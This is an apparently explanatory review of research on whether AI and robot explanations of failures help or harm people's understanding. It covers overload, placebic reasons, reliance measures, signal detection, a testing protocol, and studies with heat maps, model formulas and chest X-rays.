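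In one test with 116 people, the robot displayed either a 14-word message that it knew the closest exit or a 64-word message that also described the emergency, its camera and its knowledge of the building. The long message did not persuade more people to follow the robot, but it added about 7.5 seconds to the average evacuation time. The paper gives a p-value of 0.004 for this delay, but its test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.05, so it is unclear how strong the evidence is. A delay of a few seconds also doesn't show that people understood the situation less well.

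A better test of overload would give everyone the same useful fact, add true but irrelevant details for half of them, and then ask everyone what caused the failure. If those given the extra details did just as well, even in a hurry, designers would have little reason to worry about overload. Experiments that vary the level of detail in robots' speech come closer to this test.

### Too little detail

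A short explanation can do harm by directing a person's guess to the wrong cause, even though it gives them more information than no explanation would. "Could not find a remote control" draws Ben's attention to the remote, and the usual reason for not finding something on a table is that it isn't there. He would think the book a likelier cause only if he knew that robots often fail to recognise partly covered objects. Otherwise, he assumes the robot failed for the same reason a person would.

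This can happen even if Ben reads the sentence correctly. He may know that the robot never said where the remote was and still have to decide where to look.

The chatbot experiment in *Explanation Navigator* provides some indirect evidence that people fill gaps in an explanation by guessing. Warning people that an explanation could not answer their question helped, but they did better still when they also received one that could. For the curves, this raised the share of correct answers from about a third to three fifths. One possible reason is that people keep guessing until they have something better. Another, which Xuan and colleagues suggest, is that seeing the two explanations side by side makes the limits of each clearer.

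The missing knowledge may also be specific. In the 2024 experiment, more educated people did better on both stated and unstated information. A background in science or technology helped people understand what was stated in an explanation, but didn't detectably help them recognise what was left out. People who were better at reading graphs did slightly worse on the stated information, which is evidence against the idea that general skill is enough. People probably need to know how the particular explanation was made or, in Ben's case, how the robot sees.

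If this mechanism is right, people who receive a short explanation should name a wrong cause more often than people who receive none, and adding a sentence of background knowledge should remove the difference. If most people answered that they did not know the cause, that would be evidence against the mechanism. People rarely gave that answer in the interviews about Alex, but the interviewer had asked them for an answer.

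### Reassurance that stops people checking

A smooth explanation can also make the matter seem settled, so that the owner sees no need to walk over to the table, look at the camera image or ask someone else. Even an explanation that contains nothing false might therefore keep the owner from finding the book.

In 1978, the psychologists Langer, Blank and Chanowitz found that people were more likely to agree to a request when it came with a reason, even if the reason added no information. They called such reasons "placebic", after placebo pills, which contain no active drug. A placebic reason should not persuade anyone who thinks about its content, so the result suggests that people sometimes respond only to the form of an explanation.

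Nayyar and colleagues borrowed this idea for their evacuation robot. In their main experiment, they showed each of 240 people one of four messages and compared this group with people from an earlier experiment whose robot had displayed no message.

| Robot's message | Share who followed the robot |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| A request to follow it | 22% |
| The same request, "because I am a robot" | 25% |
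| The same request, "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| The same request, "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

The results of Nayyar and colleagues do not establish their summary's claim that explanations make people more likely to follow the robot even when they are uninformative. Only three percentage points more people followed the robot when it gave a placebic reason than when it made a plain request, and the difference was not statistically significant. Nayyar and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between the placebic reason and no message was not significant either. Only the reason with content clearly led more people to follow the robot, and it was a poor reason to prefer the robot's exit because the crowd's exit was just as close.

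According to a review by Bove and colleagues, other experiments have found that people trust an AI system more when it gives an explanation, regardless of the explanation's quality. But trust and obedience don't measure understanding. To test whether reassurance harms understanding, researchers would need to record whether people check less after an explanation and whether they miss something they would otherwise have found. If people checked just as often, reassurance could not be harming their understanding by making them check less.

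People may be easy to reassure because they tend to think they understand more than they do. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later paper on individual differences in the illusion, describes their experiment. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood how 48 things work, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them and rated their understanding again, and their ratings fell. Participants overestimated their understanding more for causal mechanisms than for facts, stories or procedures such as cooking pasta.

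One possible reason is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works, as *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests. An owner who knows what to say to a robot and how it usually responds may also feel familiar with how it works.

The usual account of the illusion is that writing an explanation of something exposes the gaps in what a person knows about it. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* challenges this account with three experiments in which people who tried to explain one thing also reported knowing less about unrelated things. After explaining how a zip works, for example, they gave lower ratings to their knowledge of how snow forms. Trying to explain something may make people more modest about their knowledge in general, rather than reveal a specific gap.

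On either account, trying to explain something reduces overconfidence, and people who are given a ready-made explanation don't have to try. According to Xuan and colleagues, Chromik and colleagues found that people overestimate how much they learn from explainable AI's explanations of individual predictions. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* argues that the source also matters, because people who believe in its authority may mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one. It predicts that such illusions will grow as AI makes answers easier to get. This is a reasonable worry about fluent explanations from language models, but the essay argues for it rather than testing it experimentally.

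### Looking for a rule and missing the exceptions

People often explain an event by looking for a pattern it fits. This usually helps them learn, but it can make them pay less attention to cases that don't fit. Someone who decides that a robot fails when the room is untidy may overlook the time it failed in a tidy one.

In *The Hazards of Explanation* (2013), Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder tested this with 240 people who learned to sort ten imaginary vehicles into two categories, called Dax and Kez. Each vehicle had its own colour, so people could always succeed by memorising the colours. The categories also followed a pattern, with one suited to cold climates and the other to hot ones. This pattern always held for half of the participants, but for the other half, two of the ten vehicles broke it in each round.

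After learning the right category for a vehicle, some participants had to explain aloud why it might belong there. The others said aloud whatever they were thinking, so that both groups were talking and studying for the same amount of time. Each participant continued until they had sorted every vehicle correctly or completed 15 rounds.

When the pattern always held, the people who explained learned slightly faster, though this could have been chance. When the pattern had exceptions, 52% of the explainers never sorted all ten vehicles correctly, compared with 25% of those who only thought aloud. The explainers learned more about the climate features and less about the colours, which suggests that they kept looking for a rule when memorising the vehicles would have worked better.

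A second experiment, with 164 people, replaced the vehicles with descriptions of people who rarely or frequently gave to charity. Age and personality predicted how often each person gave, either perfectly or with exceptions. Again, explaining increased mistakes only when there were exceptions. The extra mistakes were mainly about the exceptions, and they persisted into the last of five rounds, after participants had repeatedly seen the right answers.

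These participants produced their own explanations, and a person who receives one from a robot may think differently. The experiments are most relevant to someone who watches a system fail and tries to work out why. A system that normally works can fail in several unrelated ways, and a person who looks for one rule behind all the failures will probably get some of them wrong. To extend the finding to received explanations, researchers would need to show that people who are given a general rule miss more exceptions than people who see the same failures without it.

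Williams and colleagues point out that ignoring exceptions can also be useful, for example when a pattern is real but the observations are noisy. Still, their results complicate one obvious remedy for overconfidence, asking people to explain the failure in their own words. Explaining it may show people how little they know, but it may also commit them to a rule that is too simple.

### Is the fault in the explanation or in how people interpret it?

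Bove and colleagues divide failures of explanation into two groups. In system-specific failures, the system's prediction may be wrong, its explanation may not match the model, or its explanations may contradict each other. In user-specific failures, the prediction and explanation are technically sound, but the person can't use the explanation or draws a wrong conclusion from it. The explanation may come in a form that doesn't suit their question or conflict with their expert knowledge, or they may have a bias, such as giving too much weight to the first thing they hear.

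The division is useful because each problem needs a different repair. If a robot names a false cause, engineers should correct the explanation. If people misread a correct chart, making it more accurate won't help, and the designers need to watch people use it.

Some failures are hard to assign to either the explanation or the user. Bove and colleagues count an explanation that is too technical for its audience as a user-specific failure, but they trace it to designers who never asked what users needed, so the user would be right to call it a fault in the explanation.

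Unstable explanations are harder still. Suppose two applicants for credit seem almost identical, but the system gives very different explanations of their scores. There are at least three possible reasons:

- The explanation method may rely on random sampling, so that it gives different results even for the same applicant. This is a fault in the method.
- The model may really treat the two applicants differently. The explanations are then correct, and may reveal a fault in the model.
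- The applicants may seem alike only to the user, who doesn't know which differences matter to the model.

A user who sees only the two explanations cannot tell which reason applies. In the second case, making the explanations more stable would hide a real problem.

The misreadings of Alex's score also do not fit the division. The same curves that showed clearly what would happen if Alex paid more bills on time were a poor guide to what had mattered most. Xuan and colleagues therefore attribute the failure to the combination of what an explanation shows, what the person wants to know and what the person assumes in order to connect the two.

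Bove and colleagues similarly argue that some failures come from a mismatch between parts that each work as intended, and that engineers may respond by changing the wrong part. They mention researchers who trained new models so that two popular explanation methods, LIME and SHAP, would disagree less about them. This may spare users a confusing contradiction, but it changes the model to suit the explanations, which were meant to show how the model works.

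## How can the direction of an explanation's effect be measured?

Whether an explanation does harm depends on how well people would have understood the failure without it, so the simplest measure is a subtraction:

Signed effect = share of right answers with the explanation − share of right answers without it

Suppose a team shows the video of the Pepper robot to 100 people and asks each what caused the failure, and 50 name the right cause. The team then plays the robot's explanation and asks again, and 58 get it right. The signed effect is +8 percentage points, and a negative number would mean that the explanation harmed understanding.

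### What the average hides

A net gain of eight people doesn't mean that only eight changed their minds. The team can see what happened by counting each person's two answers together:

| | Right after the explanation | Wrong after the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 38 | 12 | 50 |
| Wrong at first | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 58 | 42 | 100 |

Twenty people moved from a wrong answer to a right one, and 12 moved from a right answer to a wrong one, as Ben did. Those 12 make up 24% of the people who were right at first. An explanation that corrected eight people and misled nobody would have the same signed effect of +8, but most manufacturers would much rather ship that one.

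Researchers who study medical decision aids have long called such cases "negative consultations". *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI in pathology, uses the term for cases in which a wrong output from the system overrides a person's correct first judgement. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, combine both directions in one number, dominance orientation, which is changes to a right answer minus changes to a wrong one, divided by all changes. It runs from −1 to +1, and in the example it is (20 − 12) / 32, or +0.25. The number is easy to misread without the count of changes, because an explanation that changed one person's answer for the better and left the other 99 unchanged would score +1.

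### Why a control group should also answer twice

People change their answers for reasons unrelated to the explanation. They may notice the remote on a second viewing, or take the repeated question as a hint that their first answer was wrong. They also improve with practice. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme, first in ten training trials with feedback and then in ten test trials without it. Four groups had some form of AI assistance and one had none. All five got better at telling when the theme was present, so a researcher who had followed only one of the assisted groups could easily have credited the AI with the improvement.

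Researchers can correct for this with a control group that answers twice and gets no explanation in between. Suppose that another 100 people, half of them right at first, watch the video again instead. Nine move from wrong to right and four from right to wrong, a gain of five points. The explanation then accounts for only three of the original eight points. About eight of the 12 people who gave up a right answer did so because of the explanation, since around four would probably have done so anyway.

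In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) used this design to test heat maps over text. About 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, saw an AI system's verdicts, and could then change their answers. For half of them, the system also highlighted the words that had influenced its verdict. After the advice, accuracy rose by 2.45 points in the group with highlights and fell by 1.56 points in the group without, so the signed effect of the highlights was about +4 points. Measuring only the first group's gain would have understated this effect, as would comparing only the two groups' final answers, because the group with highlights happened to start out slightly less accurate.

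A team can avoid the practice problem by comparing separate groups who each answer once. If people are assigned to the groups at random, and 58% are right with the explanation and 50% without, the difference of eight points is a fair estimate of the signed effect. But nobody answers both with and without the explanation, so the team can't count the people it harmed. That number could be anywhere from 0 to 42 in every 100. The explanation might correct eight people and mislead none, or it might correct all 50 who would otherwise be wrong and mislead 42 of the 50 who would otherwise be right.

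Asking people for a diagnosis both before and after an explanation has a drawback, because they may defend their first answer. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets of decisions that people made with AI advice. When a person's own judgement was wrong and the AI's was right, they switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time. Some of this reluctance may come from having already committed to an answer, whereas an owner at home usually hears the robot's explanation before anyone asks for a diagnosis. Most researchers accept this drawback. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on when people follow AI advice, and 20 of them collected an answer before showing the advice. Researchers could add a group that answers only once, after the explanation, and check whether it does about as well as the group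 that answers twice.

A study can also show each person explanations for some cases and not for others. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students each examined 80 medical images, some with one of three kinds of explanation and some with none. Differences in skill between people matter much less in this design. However, someone who learns how the system works from the explained images may use that knowledge on the unexplained ones, which would make the explanations look less useful than they are.

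### Discrimination and acceptance tendency

Researchers often test whether people notice failures by showing them a mix of right and wrong outputs and asking them to accept or reject each one. An explanation can change the results either by improving discrimination (people's ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones) or by changing acceptance tendency (how readily they accept any output, whether right or wrong).

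Signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no judgements, separates the two. It needs two rates. The hit rate is the share of right outputs that people accept, and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrong outputs that they accept. The theory supposes that every output gives a person some impression of how right it looks. These impressions vary along a bell curve, and the curve for right outputs sits somewhat higher than the curve for wrong ones. The person accepts any output whose impression passes a threshold. The distance between the two curves, measured in standard deviations, is called d-prime:

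d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A d-prime of zero means that people cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones. Benk and Miller measure acceptance tendency by the position of the threshold, c = −0.5 × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]. A lower c means that people accept outputs more readily.

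Suppose that people accept 60% of right outputs and 50% of wrong ones without an explanation. With an explanation, they accept 75% and 65%.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted (hit rate) | 60% | 75% |
| Wrong outputs accepted (false-alarm rate) | 50% | 65% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.253 − 0 = 0.25 | 0.674 − 0.385 = 0.29 |
| Threshold (c) | −0.13 | −0.53 |

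D-prime has barely changed, but the threshold for accepting an output has dropped a lot, so people are mostly accepting more outputs, both right and wrong. A researcher who tested only right outputs would report a 15-point gain, while one who tested only wrong outputs would report a 15-point loss.

Benk and Miller found a shift of this kind. Their simulated AI gave the right verdict on 70% of the word sets. Compared with people who worked alone, the threshold was 0.19 lower for people who received only the AI's recommendation and 0.34 lower for people who also received an explanation and a sign of its uncertainty. Neither d-prime nor overall accuracy differed detectably between the groups. People who knew more about the task had a higher d-prime but not a detectably different threshold. A hit in this experiment meant saying that a theme was present when it was, so the lower threshold shows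 that people needed less evidence to say yes. It doesn't directly show that they accepted more of the AI's mistakes.

D-prime is hard to use when each person judges only a few outputs. Someone who accepts all four right outputs has a hit rate of 100%, and z of 100% is infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of outputs, which changes this hit rate to 4.5 out of 5, or 90%. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses this correction to measure how well people recognise AI teammates. With so few outputs, the correction strongly affects the result, so it is better to show each person more of them. Another option is A-prime, which doesn't assume bell curves. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) adopts it for assessing the explanations given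 by systems that recommend products.

### Scoring reliance on right and wrong advice separately

People often get advice from a system on questions they could also answer alone, as in the experiment with hotel reviews. Accepting the advice then doesn't prove that it influenced them, because they may have held the same view before seeing it. Campagner and colleagues analysed more than 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians and found that the clinicians agreed with the AI up to 81% of the time, but this rate doesn't measure how much the AI influenced them.

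Schemmer and colleagues therefore use the person's first answer to sort every decision into one of eight patterns. They score only the four in which the person and the system disagree at first:

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | How it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Success for relative AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Failure for relative AI reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Success for relative self-reliance |
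| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Failure for relative self-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right or wrong | Not scored |
| Right | Right | Right or wrong | Not scored |

Relative AI reliance, the share of successes in the first pair of rows, is how often people who were initially wrong switched to the AI's answer when it was right. Relative self-reliance, the share of successes in the second pair, is how often people who were initially right kept their answer when the AI was wrong. In the hotel review experiment, highlighting words raised relative AI reliance from 30% to 39%, while relative self-reliance went from 72% to 69%.

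Reporting both numbers is useful because an explanation can raise one and lower the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people who saw explanations with examples switched to right advice more often than people who saw only which features had mattered. But they also resisted wrong advice less often than people who saw no explanation, so a single accuracy score might have shown almost no effect.

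Researchers don't yet agree on which measure to use. Ten of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review compared only the AI's advice with the person's final answer. This method counts a person who was wrong from the start and received wrong advice as relying too much on the AI, although the AI didn't change their answer. Another ten used the measures proposed by Schemmer and colleagues. The remaining two followed *AI Shall Have No Dominion* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023), which measures how often a system changes people's decisions and whether the changes are for the better.

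The unscored rows are a serious gap for explanations of failures. Schemmer and colleagues leave them out because it is hard to tell whom a person relied on when the person and the system agreed. But someone who makes the same mistake as the system may read its explanation, see that the reasoning is bad and correct the answer. Neither measure counts this, although it is about the best result an explanation of a wrong output can achieve. The scored rows can also contain few cases. Each person in the experiment received wrong advice on eight reviews, and only the reviews they had first judged correctly counted towards relative self-reliance.

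None of these measures shows why people accepted or rejected the advice. Baer and colleagues point out that an explanation may change a team's accuracy by changing how much people trust the system, even if they don't understand it any better.

### Predicting what the system will do

Forward simulation tests understanding of the system more directly. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, participants first made 20 practice predictions, learning after each one what the simulated AI had decided, and then made the 20 that counted. The heat maps stayed on the screen throughout.

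All four groups in that experiment saw heat maps, which differed only in how correct they were. The experiment can therefore measure what people lose when heat maps become less correct, but not whether heat maps help or harm compared with no explanation. That would have required some participants to learn from the curves and the AI's decisions alone.

Wachowiak and colleagues describe a version suited to robots, in which people watch the robot for a while, with or without explanations, and then predict what it will do in a new situation. Someone who has seen Pepper miss the remote under the book might have to say whether Pepper would find a remote under a newspaper, or a plate half hidden by a towel. In a related test, counterfactual simulation, people see an input, a wrong output and its explanation, and say what would have to change for the output to be right. When the wrong output is a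 robot's mistake, answering that question is close to choosing a remedy.

The test cases should include failures, where the system's answer differs from the right one. If the system is usually right, people can predict most of its outputs by working out the right answer, without knowing anything about how the system works. The cases should also be balanced between the possible outputs. If the robot succeeds in nine cases out of ten, a participant who always predicts success will score 90%.

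Removing the explanation before the test measures whether people have learned enough about the system to predict well without it, rather than how well they predict with an explanation such as a heat map on the screen. An owner needs that knowledge when the robot stops and its explanation is wrong or missing. An explanation can also do harm after it is gone. According to Baer and colleagues, the experiment in *Don't be Fooled* (2024) found that incorrect explanations of architectural styles left people worse at classifying buildings on their own afterwards.

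### Design choices that can reverse the sign

The same explanation can look helpful or harmful depending on how a researcher sets up the test, most obviously on the choice of comparison group. In a hypothetical test, 48% of people name the right cause after hearing a robot's explanation, compared with 50% of those who hear no explanation and 40% of those who hear a false one. The explanation's effect is −2 percentage points relative to no explanation and +8 relative to the false one.

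An explanation can legitimately be compared with no explanation, a wrong one, or an older or vaguer one, but these comparisons answer different questions. Comparing it with no explanation shows whether to explain at all. Comparing it with a wrong explanation shows whether people respond to the content, but a wrong explanation is easy to improve on because it can do harm. Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024), in *Explanations Considered Harmful*, found that misleading explanations could lead people to misjudge even correct advice. Comparing it with an older or vaguer explanation shows whether the new one is an improvement. Das and Chernova (2021), in *Semantic-Based Explainable AI*, compared sentences such as "credit card is occluded" with more specific ones that said the card was underneath a newspaper. Even if the specific sentences work better, the vague ones could still be worse than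 no explanation.

Researchers can also compare against a group that receives an empty, or placebic, explanation, such as "the robot stopped because it could not continue". In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), people looked at the explanations and several linked them to higher trust, but the explanations didn't significantly change how much advice people accepted. The paper suggests a placebic effect, which is plausible, but a comparison with empty explanations could have tested it.

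The share of failures among the test items matters just as much. In the earlier example, the explanation made people accept 15 points more of both right and wrong outputs. The resulting change in the number of correct judgements depends entirely on the mixture:

| Share of outputs that are right | Correct judgements without explanation | Correct judgements with explanation | Signed effect |
|---|---|---|---|
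| 90% | 59% | 71% | +12 points |
| 50% | 55% | 55% | 0 |
| 10% | 51% | 39% | −12 points |

People behave the same way in all three rows. When most outputs are right, accepting more of them raises accuracy, even for someone who can't tell right outputs from wrong ones. Berger and colleagues give a real example, though it didn't involve explanations. They tested a procedure in which a person and an AI judge a case independently and a second person settles disagreements. Compared with giving one person the AI's advice, this procedure was about 10 percentage points more accurate when the AI was right and 12 points less accurate when it was wrong. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. With equal numbers of right and wrong outputs, it would have been slightly less accurate.

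Schemmer and colleagues used a system that was 86% accurate but chose reviews on which it was right only half the time. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, a study of language models, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) also made half of the answers wrong. An even mixture suits research because it gives enough failures to measure and doesn't reward participants for accepting every answer. But the overall result doesn't predict the effect of explanations in a home where the robot fails once a month. To estimate that, a team can report the results for right and wrong outputs separately and weight them by how often each occurs in use.

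Researchers must also choose who takes part, and especially whether participants can check the answer themselves. People who can see the table may find the cause without the robot's help, so an explanation has little to add, but it can still mislead them. In the example with 100 people, the explanation corrected 40% of those who were wrong and misled 24% of those who were right. At the same rates, in a group where 80 people start out right, it would correct eight people and mislead about 19, for a signed effect of −11. The rates would probably change too, since people who can check are harder to mislead. Still, an explanation has almost no chance to help if everyone tested already knows the answer, or to harm if everyone is lost. Palod and colleagues recruited people who knew some science but couldn't solve the problems, so that the explanation would matter.

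Finally, an explanation can leak the answer to the test. If the robot says "I failed because I could not find a remote control" and the researcher then asks whether anything went wrong, every listener will say yes. In forward simulation, an explanation written after the output may state that output. A question about the cause has the same problem if people can pass by repeating the robot's sentence. Scores then rise without any gain in understanding, which can hide harm on harder questions. Researchers can guard against this by telling the control group everything the explanation gives away, such as the fact that the robot failed, except the reason. They can also ask about new cases that the explanation didn't mention.

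### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no harm"

A non-significant result means that the data are compatible with no effect, but they may be equally compatible with a large one. In the original example, 20 of 100 people improved and 12 got worse. The 95% confidence interval for the net change (the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well) runs from about −3 to +19 points. The experiment would be too small to show that the explanation helps or to rule out slight harm.

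Schemmer and colleagues rely too heavily on a non-significant result. They argue that the highlights didn't simply make people follow the AI more often, because that would also have significantly reduced people's resistance to wrong advice. Relative self-reliance, which measures that resistance, fell by 2.4 points, but the change was not significant (p = 0.54). However, the reported test statistic implies a confidence interval for the change from roughly −10 to +5 points, so the loss on wrong advice could be as large as the nine-point gain on right advice.

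*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) handles a similar result better. Written explanations significantly raised the share of right advice that people followed, from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice that they overrode went from 40.0% to 37.7%, which was not a significant change, and the interval around the second figure runs from about 32% to 44%. These two results don't establish that explanations increased reliance only on right advice, because a significant result and a non-significant one may not differ significantly from each other. The paper tested whether the effect on reliance differed between right and wrong advice, found no clear evidence that it did (p = 0.387), and warned readers not to conclude that the explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

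To show that an explanation is harmless, a team has to say beforehand how much harm would matter. Berger and colleagues similarly treated results within one percentage point of each other as practically equivalent. A manufacturer that considers a loss of five points unacceptable can call the explanation safe on that question only if the whole confidence interval for the effect lies above −5.

Ruling out a small loss in accuracy takes more people than most experiments have. Suppose each person answers one question, and half would answer correctly with or without the explanation. To have an 80% chance of ruling out a five-percentage-point loss, an experiment would need about 1,570 people with the explanation and as many without. The experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had 309 participants on average. Asking each person about several failures reduces the number of people needed, but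 less than proportionally, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other.

### A short protocol

A team that wants to test a home robot's explanations before release could proceed as follows.

1. Write down who the explanation is for and which questions it should help them answer, such as what caused the failure, what to do now and when it will happen again. For each question, set the smallest loss that would count as harm, and use it to decide how many people to recruit.
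2. Record a set of tasks with known outcomes and causes, about half of them failures. Include some failures whose cause people can see for themselves and some whose cause they can't.
3. Assign people at random to receive the explanation, an empty explanation or none. Tell all three groups whatever the explanation would otherwise give away, and give them the same amount of time.
4. For each failure, ask for the cause and the remedy before the explanation and again afterwards, with "I don't know" as a possible answer. That option separates people who become unsure from people who, like Ben, settle on a wrong cause. Have a further group answer only once, after the explanation, to check whether asking twice changes the result.
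5. Take the explanation away. Show new tasks, stop each recording before the outcome, and ask people to predict whether the robot will succeed. Then show finished tasks and ask whether the robot did what it should have done.
6. For each group, report the signed effect and the number of people who moved in each direction. For the finished tasks, report how often people accepted successes and failures, with d-prime and the threshold. Keep apart the results for people who could and could not check the cause. If people also rate the explanation, report the ratings separately.
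7. Calculate a confidence interval for every effect, using a method that allows for several answers from the same person. If an interval lies entirely below zero, the explanation is harmful on that question and needs changing. If it includes both zero and the loss set in the first step, the team doesn't yet know and should test more people.

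## Do explanations help people recognise the mistakes of image and data models?

If heat maps show people how an image classifier works, they should help people work out what mistake it made. Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, tested this with 150 workers from a website for small paid tasks. Each worker saw a photograph with its correct label, was told that an algorithm had mislabelled it, and tried to pick the label the algorithm had given it from five options. A blind guess therefore had a one in five chance of being right. The other four options were random labels from the classifier's list of 1,000.

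Some workers also saw five heat maps of the photograph on the same page. Three blacked out everything except the 20%, 40% or 50% of the photograph that most influenced the classifier. The other two scored each part of the photograph in different ways.

| Wrong label guessed correctly | Without heat maps | With heat maps | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 81% | 73% | −8 points |
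| Second experiment | 73% | 63% | −10 points |

Shen and Huang describe this as a fall of roughly 10%, though in relative terms the falls were about 10% and 14%. The second experiment is the better test because it used the same 200 photographs for two separate groups. In the first, the two conditions used different photographs and most workers took part in both. But only 42 people made the second experiment's 1,000 guesses with heat maps, and the statistical test treated photographs rather than people as the sample, so a few careless workers could account for part of the gap.

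Shen and Huang also sorted the photographs by the probable reason for the classifier's mistake. These are the results of the second experiment:

| Probable reason for the mistake | Photographs | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier looked at only part of the object | 44 | 52% | 57% |
| It labelled another object in the picture | 20 | 71% | 74% |
| It confused the object with something similar | 112 | 84% | 66% |
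| It relied on the setting, such as a bathroom for "shower curtain" | 18 | 59% | 41% |
| The supposedly correct label was wrong | 6 | 77% | 67% |

Only the drops for similar objects and for settings were statistically significant, and both also appeared in the first experiment. The photographs of similar objects account for about 95% of the net loss.

Shen and Huang offer three possible reasons for the harm. The heat maps may not have captured the classifier's behaviour well enough, they may be a poor way to convey it to people, or the methods that produce them may work badly in exactly the cases where the classifier fails.

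The results by type of mistake suggest another reason. When the classifier had confused two similar things, workers could usually find its answer by choosing the option that looked most like the photograph, which required no knowledge of classifiers. The heat maps may have distracted them from this easy method. When the classifier had looked at only part of an object, workers needed to know which part, and they were slightly more accurate with heat maps, though this could be chance. If the four false options had also resembled the object, the method would have failed and the heat maps might have looked more useful.

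### A formula that hid a mistake

Shen and Huang's workers knew that every label was wrong, but users usually have to notice mistakes themselves. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether seeing how a model works helps them do so. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model's predictions. Some also saw the model's formula, which was a perfectly correct explanation because it was the model itself. The simplest version started with a fixed amount and added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Another version used eight facts about the apartment.

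The model made a mistake that was easy to understand: it ignored the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. The researchers invented a one-bedroom, 726-square-foot apartment with three bathrooms, which the model priced $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one bathroom. They then measured how far people's estimates differed from the model's inflated price.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-fact formula were best at predicting the model's prices for ordinary apartments. But people who saw a formula corrected the inflated price less than people who saw only the prediction. The second experiment, with 750 people, found the same result using prices a tenth as high, in case New York prices had confused people. The test statistics imply a fairly small gap of about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second. For a less unusual apartment,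 with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the formula made no significant difference to how far people departed from the model's prediction.

In these experiments, the simple formula made people better at predicting the model's output but did not help them notice when that output was absurd.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people overlooked the odd layout because the formula overloaded them with information. People might also have stuck too closely to their guess at the model's price, which they had to give just before their own estimate. Those who knew the formula guessed high, while those who didn't often assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, and guessed low.

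In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices themselves before they learned about the model. Seeing the formula then made no detectable difference to how much they corrected the model's mistakes. The fourth experiment, with 800 people, left out both the early estimates and the guesses about the model. The harm from the formula returned, at about 0.4 standard deviations, so the guesses can't fully explain it.

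Some people in the fourth experiment also saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among them, seeing the formula no longer had a significant effect. This fits the idea that the formula had overloaded people with information, but the warning also told them what was wrong, so it would probably have helped whatever had made them miss it. A formula with two terms also isn't much information. People who could see where a price came from may instead have thought it better justified. For a second invented apartment, which was even smaller but also had three bathrooms, the formula's effect was about half as large with the warning as without it, so the warning may not have removed the harm completely.

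### Chest X-rays

Doctors might make better use of explanations because they know what to look for. *Fool Me Once?* tested 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. For each X-ray, an AI system suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participants said whether it was definitely present, maybe present or not present. The system was right 70% of the time. Each person judged 20 X-rays without an explanation, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both.

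Three radiologists rated how accurately each explanation described the patient's X-ray, not how faithful it was to the AI system.

Over all the X-rays together, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. The differences appeared only when the researchers separated right advice from wrong advice:

- When the advice was wrong, people with written explanations were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than people with heat maps, and 7.3 points less accurate than people with both.
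- When the advice was right but the explanation was relatively inaccurate, people with written explanations were 6.6 points more accurate than people with heat maps, and 5.7 points more accurate than people with both.

Written explanations seem to have made people more likely to agree with the AI system. People agreed 67.3% of the time when they had only a written explanation, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions. This helped when the system was right but hurt when it was wrong.

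The comparisons above are with other explanations, so they don't show whether a written explanation was worse than none. The clearest evidence that it could be worse comes from cases where wrong advice had a relatively accurate written explanation. People were then 10.1 points more likely to agree with the mistake than with no explanation.

It may seem odd that an accurate explanation can accompany a wrong diagnosis. But a sentence can correctly describe a shadow on a lung and still attribute it to the wrong disease. *Fool Me Once?* gives names to the four possible combinations:

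| | The advice is wrong | The advice is right |
|---|---|---|
| **The explanation is less accurate** | Revealing: its flaws help people spot the mistake | Confusing: its flaws make people doubt good advice |
| **The explanation is more accurate** | Misleading: its true details make the mistake convincing | Convincing: its true details support good advice |

Heat maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points in the confusing and misleading cases, compared with no explanation. A heat map and a written explanation together raised accuracy in the revealing and convincing cases, by 4.3 points according to one passage of the paper and 6.3 according to another. This benefit remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run, but some of the study's other results did not.

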